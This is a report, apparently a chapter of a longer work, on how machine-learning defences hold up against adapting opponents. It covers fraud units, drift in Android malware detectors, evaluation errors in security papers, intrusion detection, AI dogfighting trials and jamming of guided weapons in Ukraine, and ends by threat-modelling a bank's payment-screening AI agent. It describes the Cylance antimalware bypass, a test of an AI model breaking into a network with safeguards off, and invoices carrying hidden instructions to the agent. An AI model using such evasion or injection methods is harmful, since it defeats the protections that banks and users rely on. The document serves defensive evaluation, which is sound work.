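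Police can remove fraudsters, which no classifier can do. An industry-funded police unit has made 2,445 arrests and secured 1,110 convictions since 2004. UK Finance credits it with saving £273 million in 2025, up from £64.9 million the year before. These savings are estimates of what criminals would have stolen, and the fourfold jump in one year suggests that they depend heavily on a few cases or assumptions. The industry also recovered 2.8 million stolen card numbers in 2025, which let banks act before criminals could use them.

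Frontier Economics estimates that firms have spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year since the refund rule, compared with the £73 million fall in scams. Because the loss rate is averaged over an enormous number of honest payments, it can be low even when individual victims lose a lot. In 2025, the average investment scam cost its victim almost £15,000, and victims got back less than half of the money lost to such scams.

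## Malware and intrusion detectors after release

Malware researchers have large archives of dated files, though no loss records like the banks'. They can use these archives to train a detector on one year's programs and test it on later ones, which shows how its performance would have changed over time.

### Learning from the future

For years, researchers usually tested a malware detector by shuffling a collection of harmless and malicious programs, training on nine tenths of it and testing on the rest. As with payment records, this means the detector trains on examples newer than some of those it is tested on. The problem is worse for malware, which comes in families built from much the same code. Suppose a family first appears in June and the collection holds 20 variants of it. A random split puts about 18 of them in the training set, which makes the other two easy to recognise, whereas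 a detector installed in May would have had none to learn from.

Test results can also mislead if the harmless apps in a collection are newer than the malicious ones, because the detector may learn to tell new apps from old, for example by spotting recently added Android functions.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) set three conditions for a realistic test. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. The harmless and malicious apps in each part of the test must come from the same period. The share of malware in the test must match the share that users encounter, which the paper puts at about 10 percent for Android apps.

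They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall *R* (the share of malware that the detector flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

To measure ageing, they calculated F1 for each month of the test and took the area under the resulting curve, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. A detector with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months gets 0.7.

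The original study used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, training detectors on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from the next two years. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 259,230 apps and tested on those from 2015 to 2018. The detectors Drebin and DeepDrebin use the same app features, such as the permissions an app requests, but DeepDrebin is a neural network. MaMaDroid uses data on which functions call which others.

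| Study | Detector | F1, random split | F1, date order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The share of malware in the data matters as much as the dates of the apps. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised that share to 90 percent in both training and testing, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even when trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. A program that flagged every app as malware would score 0.95 on the same test.

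Published scores were also a poor guide to how the detectors ranked. MaMaDroid had the highest published F1 of the three, up to 0.99 in a test with 86 percent malware, but it came last under realistic conditions. DeepDrebin came first in the 2015–16 test with 0.64 but fell behind Drebin in the longer test. Even a ranking from a date-ordered test may hold only for the years it covers.

Training a detector on older apps and testing it on newer ones doesn't keep all future information out of the training data. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to settle, so a company training a detector at the end of 2014 would have lacked some of the labels the researchers used.

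### Twelve years of Android apps

Two newer collections of apps cover 2013 to 2025, except 2015. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gathered just over a million apps for *LAMDA* and trained detectors on those from 2013 and 2014. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used 858,859 apps for *McNdroid* and trained only on those from 2013. The table shows results for detectors that read an app's files without running it. Every row except the last is for LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

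| Measure | Close to training | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA, F1 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| LAMDA, malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| LAMDA, false alarms | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| McNdroid, F1 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| McNdroid, F1 with monthly retraining | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Except in the last row, the detectors were not updated after training, so the figures for 2018–25 are for detectors that had gone up to 12 years without an update. Antivirus companies update theirs far more often. In the last row, a different method selected up to 400 apps a month for labelling and retrained on them, which recovered much but not all of the loss. Another adaptation method, CADE, ended at 0.21.

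The decline was also uneven. In LAMDA, F1 scores fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovered between 2019 and 2022, and fell again from 2023 to 2024. Haque and colleagues couldn't find enough malware for 2017, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Because F1 tends to drop when malware makes up less of the test set, some of those dips may reflect the mix of apps. But the share of malware missed, which doesn't depend on the mix, rose from under 2 percent to 64 percent.

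### Evasion or ordinary change

Deliberate evasion, such as encrypting code so that a scanner can't read it, is only one cause of this decline. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) also lists two others. Malware authors fix faults and add functions as other programmers do, and the compilers and libraries they use change.

Makers of harmless apps have little reason to hide from malware detectors, so changes in their apps give some idea of how much ordinary change occurred. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps drifted further from their 2013 form than malware did, especially in how their functions call one another. Haque and colleagues seem to disagree, because they attribute LAMDA's low false alarm rate to harmless apps behaving consistently. But an app can change a great deal without starting to look like old malware,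 so a steady false alarm rate is weak evidence that harmless apps changed little.

Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. Windows malware writers have just as much reason to evade detection, so changes in Android itself may contribute to the drift. The evidence for this is weak because the studies used different features and time periods.

Probably none of the decline is a response to these detectors. Researchers trained them years later on archived files, so a malware author in 2017 could not have probed them. Malware authors did try to evade the antivirus products of the day, and some of those disguises will have worked against these detectors too. The decline therefore mixes ordinary ageing with evasion aimed at other products, and no one can calculate the share of each from the data.

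The way researchers label apps also hides some evasion. In all these Android collections, an app counts as malware if at least four antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal flag it, and as harmless if none do. Researchers therefore label malware that fools every product as harmless, and discard malware that only one to three products flag as uncertain.

*EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of 3.2 million files in six formats, includes a "challenge" set meant to fill this gap. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the set holds 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. The detector released with the collection catches 94.48 percent of malware in the ordinary test set, at a 1 percent false alarm rate, but substantially less of the challenge set. However, a file can evade antivirus products because it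 is new, not only because it is well disguised.

### The Cylance shortcut

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed that an attacker could evade an antivirus product by studying it. They analysed BlackBerry Cylance's CylancePROTECT, which used machine learning to score files, and found that its model had a strong bias towards files associated with a certain video game. When they gave malicious files some of the same features, the product scored them as safe.

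TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the same trick got all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 past Cylance's antimalware, along with close to 90 percent of a larger sample of 384 files.

Skylight did not warn Cylance before publishing, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). Cylance first confirmed a problem and promised a fix within days. In an update of 21 July, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, it denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. It also said it had corrected the scoring on its own servers and would release new software for customers' machines. Both sides may be right, since a file that passes the scoring model may still meet other protections when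 it runs.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, quotes Cylance's account of its repair. The company added controls to detect tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. CERT/CC judged that this should stop the published trick and make similar ones harder to find. But it did not expect an easy solution, because it saw the flaw as one example of a wider weakness in machine learning.

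A test on existing malware was very unlikely to expose this shortcut, because malware authors had no reason to imitate the game until somebody discovered that it helped them avoid detection. Once expert analysis had found the shortcut, using it took very little expertise.

### Common errors in evaluation

Laboratory detectors also learn shortcuts. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) combined 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, a mix that careless sampling can easily produce. The detector Drebin caught 96 percent of the malware in this mix, but 85 percent when the malicious apps also came from Google Play. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent, because most of the apps were harmless. One of the five features that weighed most towards labelling an app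 harmless was the web address of Google Play, so Drebin had partly learned where apps came from.

Arp and colleagues also checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common errors.

| Error | Papers at least partly affected |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias: the data do not represent the real problem | 90% |
| Data snooping: the detector trains on information it would not have in practice | 73% |
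| Unsuitable threat model | Over 50% |
| Testing only in the laboratory | Over 50% |
| Unsuitable performance measures | Over 50% |

Every paper had at least three of the ten errors, and the papers discussed only 22 percent of the instances. Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples rather than at random, so the percentages describe the field only roughly. Of the 135 authors they contacted, 49 replied, and all 49 agreed that their own paper might have at least one error.

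Most of these errors inflate a score even without an adversary. So when a detector does worse in use than in its paper, part of the gap may have existed at publication.

### Intrusion detection outside the laboratory

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed that few organisations used systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything unusual, despite years of research on them. Most organisations relied on detectors that match traffic against descriptions of known attacks.

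Their main explanation was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from samples of both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and treats everything else as suspect. But normal traffic varies enormously, and unusual traffic is mostly harmless, for instance when a department starts using a new backup service. The detector can flag unusual traffic but cannot show an analyst whether it is an attack.

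Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, while each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Suppose one connection in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99 percent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless connections. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches. Arp and colleagues call overlooking how rare attacks are the base rate fallacy.

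Sommer and Paxson discussed attackers who deliberately evade the learning, but they regarded this as a lesser problem in practice because it takes effort and skill. Their paper is therefore good evidence that laboratory scores fail to carry over to real use, but not that adversaries are the reason. It also predates today's AI systems, although even with better models, false alarms can outnumber real detections when attacks are rare.

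### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers from industry, looked for attackers who use laboratory methods and found no real incident in the AI Incident Database that stemmed from specially computed inputs. The database includes the Cylance case, but researchers, not criminals, carried it out. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also found that some entries in published lists of supposedly real attacks were demonstrations by academics with no malicious purpose.

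Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing websites, fake pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples. The researchers report that the vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. They examined a small group of the others more closely and found that these used tricks that had been known for decades.

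This evidence is useful, but it comes from pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. A well-computed attack would make a phishing page look clearly legitimate to the detector, so the people sorting the uncertain pages would never have seen it. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers wrote in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

An attacker will choose the cheapest method that works, but researchers rarely measure what methods cost. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. The papers on attacks counted queries instead, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winner last.

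The danger an attack poses depends on its cost as well as its success rate. Suppose each successful attack earns $1,000. A crude method costs $10 per target and works 5 percent of the time, for an average profit of $40 per target. A custom method works 90 percent of the time but costs $5,000 in expert work to develop. Against a single target it loses $4,100 on average, so a laboratory result of 90 percent would greatly overstate the danger. If the attacker can reuse it at no extra cost, as with the Cylance trick, it earns more on average than the crude method once there are at least six targets.

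Another reason laboratory attacks can overstate a detector's weakness is that they often target a model on its own. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence as having several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and the system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused a failure. Network intrusion detectors are also hard for outsiders to query, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, which describes simple changes made blindly as the most practical attack on them.

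But the same experiments can miss more ordinary dangers. A test that makes small, optimal changes to known phishing pages includes no pages designed from scratch, and most of the pages that the company's detector could not classify confidently were of an unfamiliar kind. Such a test also misses the decline in a detector's performance over time. MaMaDroid's F1 fell to 0.32 without anyone computing an attack on it.

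An attacker who doesn't use gradients can still do harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients, but notes that a real attacker might instead make random changes and keep the ones that work best.

### Whether AI has made attacks cheaper

Apruzzese and colleagues gathered their evidence in 2021 and 2022, before attackers had access to today's AI models. *A No-Defense Defense* repeated their conclusion in 2026, citing their work but adding no new observations of intruders.

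AI has since made some expert work much cheaper, at least in tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into the undefended Zero Energy network for a median of $168. Attack programs that use language models also needed few queries to get past most of the published defences for AI agents. If AI cut the cost of the custom-built method above from $5,000 to $100, an attacker using it on a single victim would earn an average of $800, 20 times as much as with the crude method, and the laboratory's 90 percent would be a fair forecast.

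However, these tests measure what an attack could cost and don't show what criminals now choose to do. AI also makes crude methods easier, since a language model can write a thousand different phishing pages as easily as one. A criminal who already earns enough that way has little reason to switch. The phishing study would be worth repeating with current data if it also sampled pages the detector had confidently passed.

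## Weapons: simulated contests, flight tests and the battlefield

Armies have more to gain than criminals from defeating a machine, and far more money to spend on it. Yet AI pilots learn to fight in simulators with fixed rules, much as game-playing programs do. In their best-known result, in August 2020, a program beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

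DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI could learn the basics of dogfighting. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and eight teams trained programs for it. In the final, a program from the small company Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five of its fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

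According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron trained its program, Falco, in billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other programs. Falco turned hard from the start of each fight and fired while the two aircraft were still closing head-on. The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* credits Falco with 15 valid gun shots and the human pilot, Banger, with none.

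Some of the simulator's conditions favoured Falco and others favoured Banger. An enemy could remove only some of them.

| Condition | Favoured | Could an enemy remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact knowledge of both aircraft | Falco | Yes, by jamming or deceiving sensors |
| Gun modelled as a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide | Probably Falco | No, but a real gun would |
| No safety distance between aircraft | Falco | No |
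| One opponent, no missiles | Unclear | Yes, with missiles or a second aircraft |
| No physical strain on the pilot | Banger | No |
| Falco could not learn during the event | Banger | No, but its developers could |

Perfect information is the most important of these. Banger's headset showed him roughly what Falco knew, but Falco could act on exact numbers about ten times a second. A real aircraft has to estimate an enemy's position from sensor data, and the enemy will try to make those estimates wrong. DeMay and colleagues themselves call perfect information unrealistic.

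The missing safety distance is a weaker objection than it seems, because the Air Force's training limits would not apply in real combat and an enemy could not reimpose them. In training, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take head-on gun shots. Both aircraft in the simulator routinely broke these limits, and Banger said that Falco exploited habits he had formed over years of following them.

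The simulator also did not reproduce the physical forces of a dogfight, so Banger would probably have done worse in a real aircraft. The last fight included a long turn at 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. The commander writing in The War Zone once went home and took a nap after holding 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge.

Banger began to adapt in the fifth fight, when he took Falco down towards the minimum permitted altitude and lasted longer before losing. Earlier versions of Heron's program had broken that limit in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had trained the fault away before the final, so Banger could no longer exploit it.

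The match lasted about ten minutes, so it is weak evidence of how exploitable Falco was. Five fights are also too few to measure its ordinary performance well, since a program that wins 55 percent of its fights has a 5 percent chance of winning five in a row.

Later research has removed some of these simplifications, but most remain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) lists 22 studies, half of which model no radar. Many studies match identical aircraft against each other, and many assume teammates can always communicate. Governments classify the performance of military radars, which makes realistic simulation harder.

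### From the simulator to the air

The Air Force and DARPA have since put AI pilots into real aircraft, mainly the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. Defense Daily's *AFMC Heralds Advanced Fighter Maneuver Testing of X-62A VISTA Drone* reports that AI agents performed advanced fighter manoeuvres in 12 flight tests in the first half of December 2022. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) dates the first real dogfight between a human and an AI to 2023.

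DARPA (2026) says these flights proved that an AI agent could fly a fighter in a dogfight. This claim concerns the agent's ability to control the aircraft rather than its ability to win. The result still matters because a program that had learned to exploit errors in the simulator's physics would have failed in the air.

Lockheed Martin's program for evading missiles also went from simulation to a real aircraft. Army Recognition reports that it flew more than 100 test points on the X-62A after a campaign of virtual tests, and that its behaviour carried over consistently. The missiles were presumably simulated, so the tests show that the program could fly the right manoeuvres but leave open whether those manoeuvres would defeat a missile whose designers had studied them.

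In April 2026, the Air Force tested an AI agent that lacked some of the perfect information Falco had been given. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, but in this one an infrared sensor on the X-62A located a real T-38 jet, and the agent used the live data to intercept it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but it does not give the number of failed attempts or mention decoys or jamming. The test is good evidence that an agent can work from a real sensor when nobody is trying to deceive the sensor.

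The work has also moved beyond a single unusual aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The programme will next study combat beyond visual range, where sensors and missiles matter more than tight turns. Its manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in a real war.

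So far, AI skills have therefore transferred only partly. Flying and aiming skills have carried over from simulation to real aircraft, which fits Scharre's expectation that AI would manage tasks that forces can rehearse in peacetime. The closest these tests came to an adversary was the human opponent in 2023, who presumably had to follow the safety rules that the simulator had dropped.

### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

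The war in Ukraine shows how an enemy can make a weapon less effective over months of use. The best-documented example is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that contains no AI and steers itself to a target using GPS. After tests in Arizona in 2014, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, judged the shell effective and put its reliability at 97 percent. Reliability here means that the shell worked as designed, but it can do so and still miss if an enemy jams its GPS signal.

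The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments of how Excalibur performed against Russian jamming. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* gives figures from research on nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), Patt's congressional testimony, reports a steeper fall in performance, citing Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. Defense One (2024) quotes Patt giving the same percentages but a longer period.

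| Account | Hit rate before | Hit rate after | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | Over 50%, early 2023 | Under 10% | Several months |
| Online.UA | 55% at its highest | 7% in July 2023, 6% in August | Up to seven months |
| Patt's testimony | 70% | 6% | Six weeks |
| Patt in Defense One | 70% | 6% | A few months |

The best-supported version is a fall from about 55 percent to under 10 percent over several months, although the accounts in The Washington Post and Online.UA may draw on the same Ukrainian data. Patt's figures for radios differ even more. In written testimony, he said a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing, while Defense One quotes him as saying three weeks.

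The low figures are uncertain too. According to the Ukrainian assessment, gunners fired far fewer shells later in the period, and observers did not see where many of them landed. Online.UA mentions a time when only one of 19 shells hit its target. A sample that small is compatible with a true hit rate of up to about 26 percent, which would still be a large drop from 55 percent.

JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, shows both sides adapting. It surprised Russian forces in February 2023, but within weeks jamming was making bombs miss by 65 feet to about three-quarters of a mile. The manufacturers supplied an improved version in May. Russia then stepped up its jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Jamming made JDAM less useful, but more than 60 percent of the bombs still hit for much of the year.

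Other weapons resisted jamming better. Nearly 90 percent of GBU-39 bombs, which Ukraine first received in November 2023, hit their targets. Britain's Storm Shadow missile is less vulnerable because it also compares the ground below with a stored map. Ukrainian forces sometimes attack the jammers with drones before firing guided rockets. Even so, Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that they expected the weapons then working well to lose their effectiveness within a year.

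Jamming also changed which weapons soldiers preferred. DOT&E had found that with Excalibur, gunners could hit more targets with fewer shells than with standard ammunition. By 2024, Ukrainian gunners were avoiding Excalibur, and Ukraine's command was asking for old unguided cluster rockets because jamming could not affect them. This change in ranking gives some support to the strong form of the claim about fixed-rule results, but it isn't conclusive. Gunners also disliked how long Excalibur took to program, and a jammed Excalibur may still have been more accurate than a standard shell.

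### Russian bombs become more accurate

Ukraine also jams Russian weapons, and Russia has found ways to resist. Its glide bombs carry Kometa antennas, which use several receiving elements to filter out jamming. Russia moved from four elements to eight by March 2024 and to 12 by April 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence says a version with 16 is now in mass production.

Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) describes how the Ukrainian outlet Texty tried to measure the effect from satellite images. Most targets would be outside open fields, so researchers counted how many bomb craters lay outside them. In June 2025, near Selydove in eastern Ukraine, 285 of 704 craters were outside fields, 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected if bombs had fallen at random. Near Huliaipole in May to July 2026, the ratio ranged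 from nearly 2 to 3.5.

This is a clever way to measure accuracy without help from either army, but its results for the two places are hard to compare. At Selydove, the ratio would have been only 3.2 even if all 704 craters had been outside fields. A ratio of 3.5 is possible only where less of the land lies outside fields. The researchers also did not know what the Russians were aiming at, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Between May and July the bombs became slightly less accurate, which the researchers think may mean that Ukrainian jamming was becoming more effective against them.

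### Drones, cables and onboard guidance

Small attack drones have gone through a similar contest. An operator usually steers one by radio while watching video from its camera, and a jammer can break that link. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the success rate of manually flown drones at about 10 to 20 percent.

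One way to avoid jamming is to control a drone through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. The cable, which is thinner than fishing line, trails behind the drone and carries the video and the operator's commands. According to the Atlantic Council, Russia first used these drones on a large scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian forces crossed into its Kursk region. The Ukrainians there depended on a single supply road, which made them easy to find. By October 2025, countermeasures to fibre-optic drones were in development, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal.

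Another answer is to have an onboard computer recognise the target, lock on to it and steer the last stretch, so the drone no longer needs the operator's signal. CSIS describes a kit called ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, which locks on from a kilometre away and can hit vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. The study reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate to about 70 to 80 percent, and that a target often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

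That is the strongest evidence for AI guidance in Ukraine, but it comes from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. CSIS says AI makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but the ranges it reports work out to between 3.5 and 8 times. It also says Ukrainian forces expect these drones to land within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point, so the success rate with AI may rest on a looser definition of success. The improvement is large enough that the benefit is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

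Ukrainian forces have since adopted the technology widely. In 2024 they began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a tiny share of the nearly 2 million that Ukraine built that year. The Reset's *Drone Wars*, a newsletter by the British politician Tom Tugendhat, says Ukraine planned for half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have some AI guidance. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, reports that AI guidance makes the Hornet, a drone that can fly up to 200 kilometres, much more resistant to jamming. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026.

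Russia is also using AI guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS's 2025 judgement that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield may therefore now be out of date. Russia has also been sending dozens of jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, and analysts suspect it is using the flights to train and calibrate its autonomous systems.

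### Decoys and camouflage

Onboard guidance makes jamming less useful, but it gives the enemy a reason to attack the drone's ability to recognise targets. Both armies use inflatable tanks, false artillery and elaborate camouflage. The Marines who beat DARPA's detector with a cardboard box also disguised themselves so that it would not recognise them.

CSIS lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition, which it says performs well in controlled settings and worse in real war. Elsewhere it says that AI can pick out decoys that deceive people. Both can be true, because a model may recognise the decoys it was trained on but mistake a new one for a real target. The study gives no error rates for people or machines, so it does not show which of them decoys fool more often.

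Extra sensors can help identify decoys. A thermal camera on Skydio's X10D drone can show whether a vehicle has been running recently, which would expose a cold inflatable tank. An enemy could put a heater inside the tank, but that would make each decoy more expensive, which benefits the attacker even if the heater fools the camera.

Fresh data also help. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian platform Avengers Labs holds about five million labelled battlefield images for training target recognition. Each image shows what Russian equipment looked like on the day a drone filmed it, and CSIS says the models therefore need continual updates. CSIS also describes a related system, a network of microphones that detects drones by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the developers need about a week to collect enough recordings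 to retrain the model.

### Failures that are not failures of AI

Many of the drones and missiles that failed did so because they lost a signal that any weapon of their kind needs, with or without AI. Supporters and critics of military AI both still tend to treat every failure as evidence about AI.

Skydio designed its earlier X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little or no jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. The X2 met those requirements, which were written for an enemy who did not jam, so it used fixed radio frequencies. In 2022, Russian jamming cut its links and reduced its range. Skydio told CSIS that it had warned of the problem.

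A link can also fail without an enemy attacking it. According to Kryzhanivska's November 2026 issue, new restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. After three days, all missions that used the service had reportedly failed.

Physical barriers can stop drones however good their software is. According to a RUSI report quoted by Unmanned Airspace, Russian vehicles and positions now commonly have nets, bar armour and padding, as well as short-range jammers.

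| Case | What failed | Would better AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur, 2023 | Satellite navigation | Only if it could navigate without satellites |
| Skydio X2, 2022 | Radio link | Yes, if the drone could continue alone |
| Starshield, 2026 | Satellite communications | Yes, if the crew could do without the link |
| Nets and bar armour | The drone's final approach | A little, by finding gaps |
| Inflatable tanks | Target recognition | Yes |

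Only the inflatable tanks defeat the AI itself, and AI could help in several of the other cases. Skydio's X10D, for example, can navigate by camera without GPS at altitudes of up to 300 metres, ten times the limit of earlier versions. Excalibur's decline therefore does little to show that AI fails in war, but it is good evidence that an enemy can make a weapon with a good record perform badly within months by attacking something the weapon had been able to rely on.

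### Hits without attempts

Ukraine publishes unusually detailed figures on its drones. Soldiers upload video of each strike, and specialists at the government's defence-technology programme Brave1 check it. According to Averre, the specialists recorded about 105,800 hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. The video makes these totals more credible than ordinary wartime claims, but the totals don't include the number of attempts.

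Nobody can calculate a success rate without the number of attempts. Suppose one unit launches 100 drones and hits 60 targets, while another launches 1,000 and hits 150. The second unit has more hits, but its success rate is 15 percent, compared with 60 percent for the first. Ukraine's monthly total could have more than doubled because its drones improved or because it launched more of them. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine set aside money for 9 million drones in 2026, but that isn't the number of attempts, since some drones are reusable and others are still in storage.

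The scoring system widens the gap. Units earn points for verified hits and spend them on new equipment, so they have much more reason to record successful strikes than failed ones.

Most of the people who provide the figures stand to gain from them. Ukrainian officials spoke to The Washington Post partly to draw attention to weapons they wanted the United States to fix. Manufacturers who spoke to CSIS sell the systems they described. Ukraine now offers allies access to its battlefield data, and Britain and Denmark have signed agreements. These interests do not make the figures false, and the Excalibur assessments are fairly credible because Ukraine had prepared them for its suppliers, who could check them against their own knowledge of the shell.

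Much of the rest is secret because both armies have reason to conceal which countermeasures work. An exploit that the enemy has not noticed will not appear in any public report. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre finds that Ukraine has produced a wealth of evidence, but countries are still learning from it in an unstructured and fragmented way.

Controlled comparisons are especially rare. The closest is the GBU-39, which Ukraine dropped from aircraft as a bomb and, in modified form, launched from the ground as a rocket. The air-dropped version hit nearly 90 percent of the time, but Ukrainian officials called the ground-launched version ineffective. The two share a warhead and much of their guidance, so how a weapon reaches its target seems to matter a great deal. But the ground-launched version also had tactical and logistical problems, so jamming doesn't fully explain its poor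 performance.

Patt also cites Watling's research showing that Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones achieved about 50 percent "efficiency", while units that had to wait for a company to do it struggled to reach 20 percent. This fits the pattern in fraud, where a defender who responds within days limits the damage. However, units with their own programmers probably also had better pilots and more money, and Patt does not say how efficiency was measured.

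## How to test a system that will face adaptive opponents

In a planned test, you can count every attempt and repeat an attack with and without a defence. Reports from Ukraine rarely include the number of attempts, and nobody can refight a battle with one thing changed. Planned testing takes eight steps, from defining the harm to repeating the test whenever something changes.

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to screen its customers' outgoing payments. The agent reads the amount, the payee's history and any attached invoice or message. It then releases the payment, refuses it or holds it for staff to review. All the figures for this bank are invented.

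### Define the harm and the whole system

A good measure of the agent's performance is all the money that the bank and its customers lose to fraud, by any route, plus the cost of delaying honest payments. Counting only the fraudulent payments that the agent releases would miss cases where a fraudster phones the bank and talks someone into releasing a held payment. If the measure left out the cost of delays, an agent that refused every payment would get a perfect score.

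The test should therefore cover everything that can let a payment out. At this bank, that means the agent, the log-in page, the phone line, the staff who review held payments and the company that supplies the agent's language model. The test should also cover what happens when the agent is slow. Online sellers generally let an order through if the fraud check takes too long. If the bank does the same with payments, an attacker can get past the agent by overloading it.

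### Write a threat model

The threat model needs at least one entry for each of the four ways in which an opponent can depart from a fixed test.

| Departure | What a fraudster might do | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal but unforeseen moves | Split £9,000 into 30 ordinary-looking payments | Sequences of payments over several weeks |
| Altered inputs | Hide instructions to the agent in an invoice | Attackers who write their own invoices |
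| Disabled or deceived sensors and links | Overload the service that supplies payees' histories | Trials with each data source slow, missing or false |
| A different goal or part of the system | Persuade staff to release a held payment, or trick the agent into blocking a rival firm's wages | The phone line, the staff and a count of honest payments stopped |

The bank also has to decide what attackers know and what they can spend. It chooses two kinds of attacker with the same budget. One knows only what any customer could find out, and the other has the agent's design documents, which a former employee might sell.

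The threat model should also list what it leaves out. This bank has no permission to attack its language-model supplier, so even a perfect test result would provide no evidence about a break-in there. Because no list of moves is complete, the bank sets aside a tenth of the testers' time for attacks that aren't on the list.

### Keep a static test as a baseline

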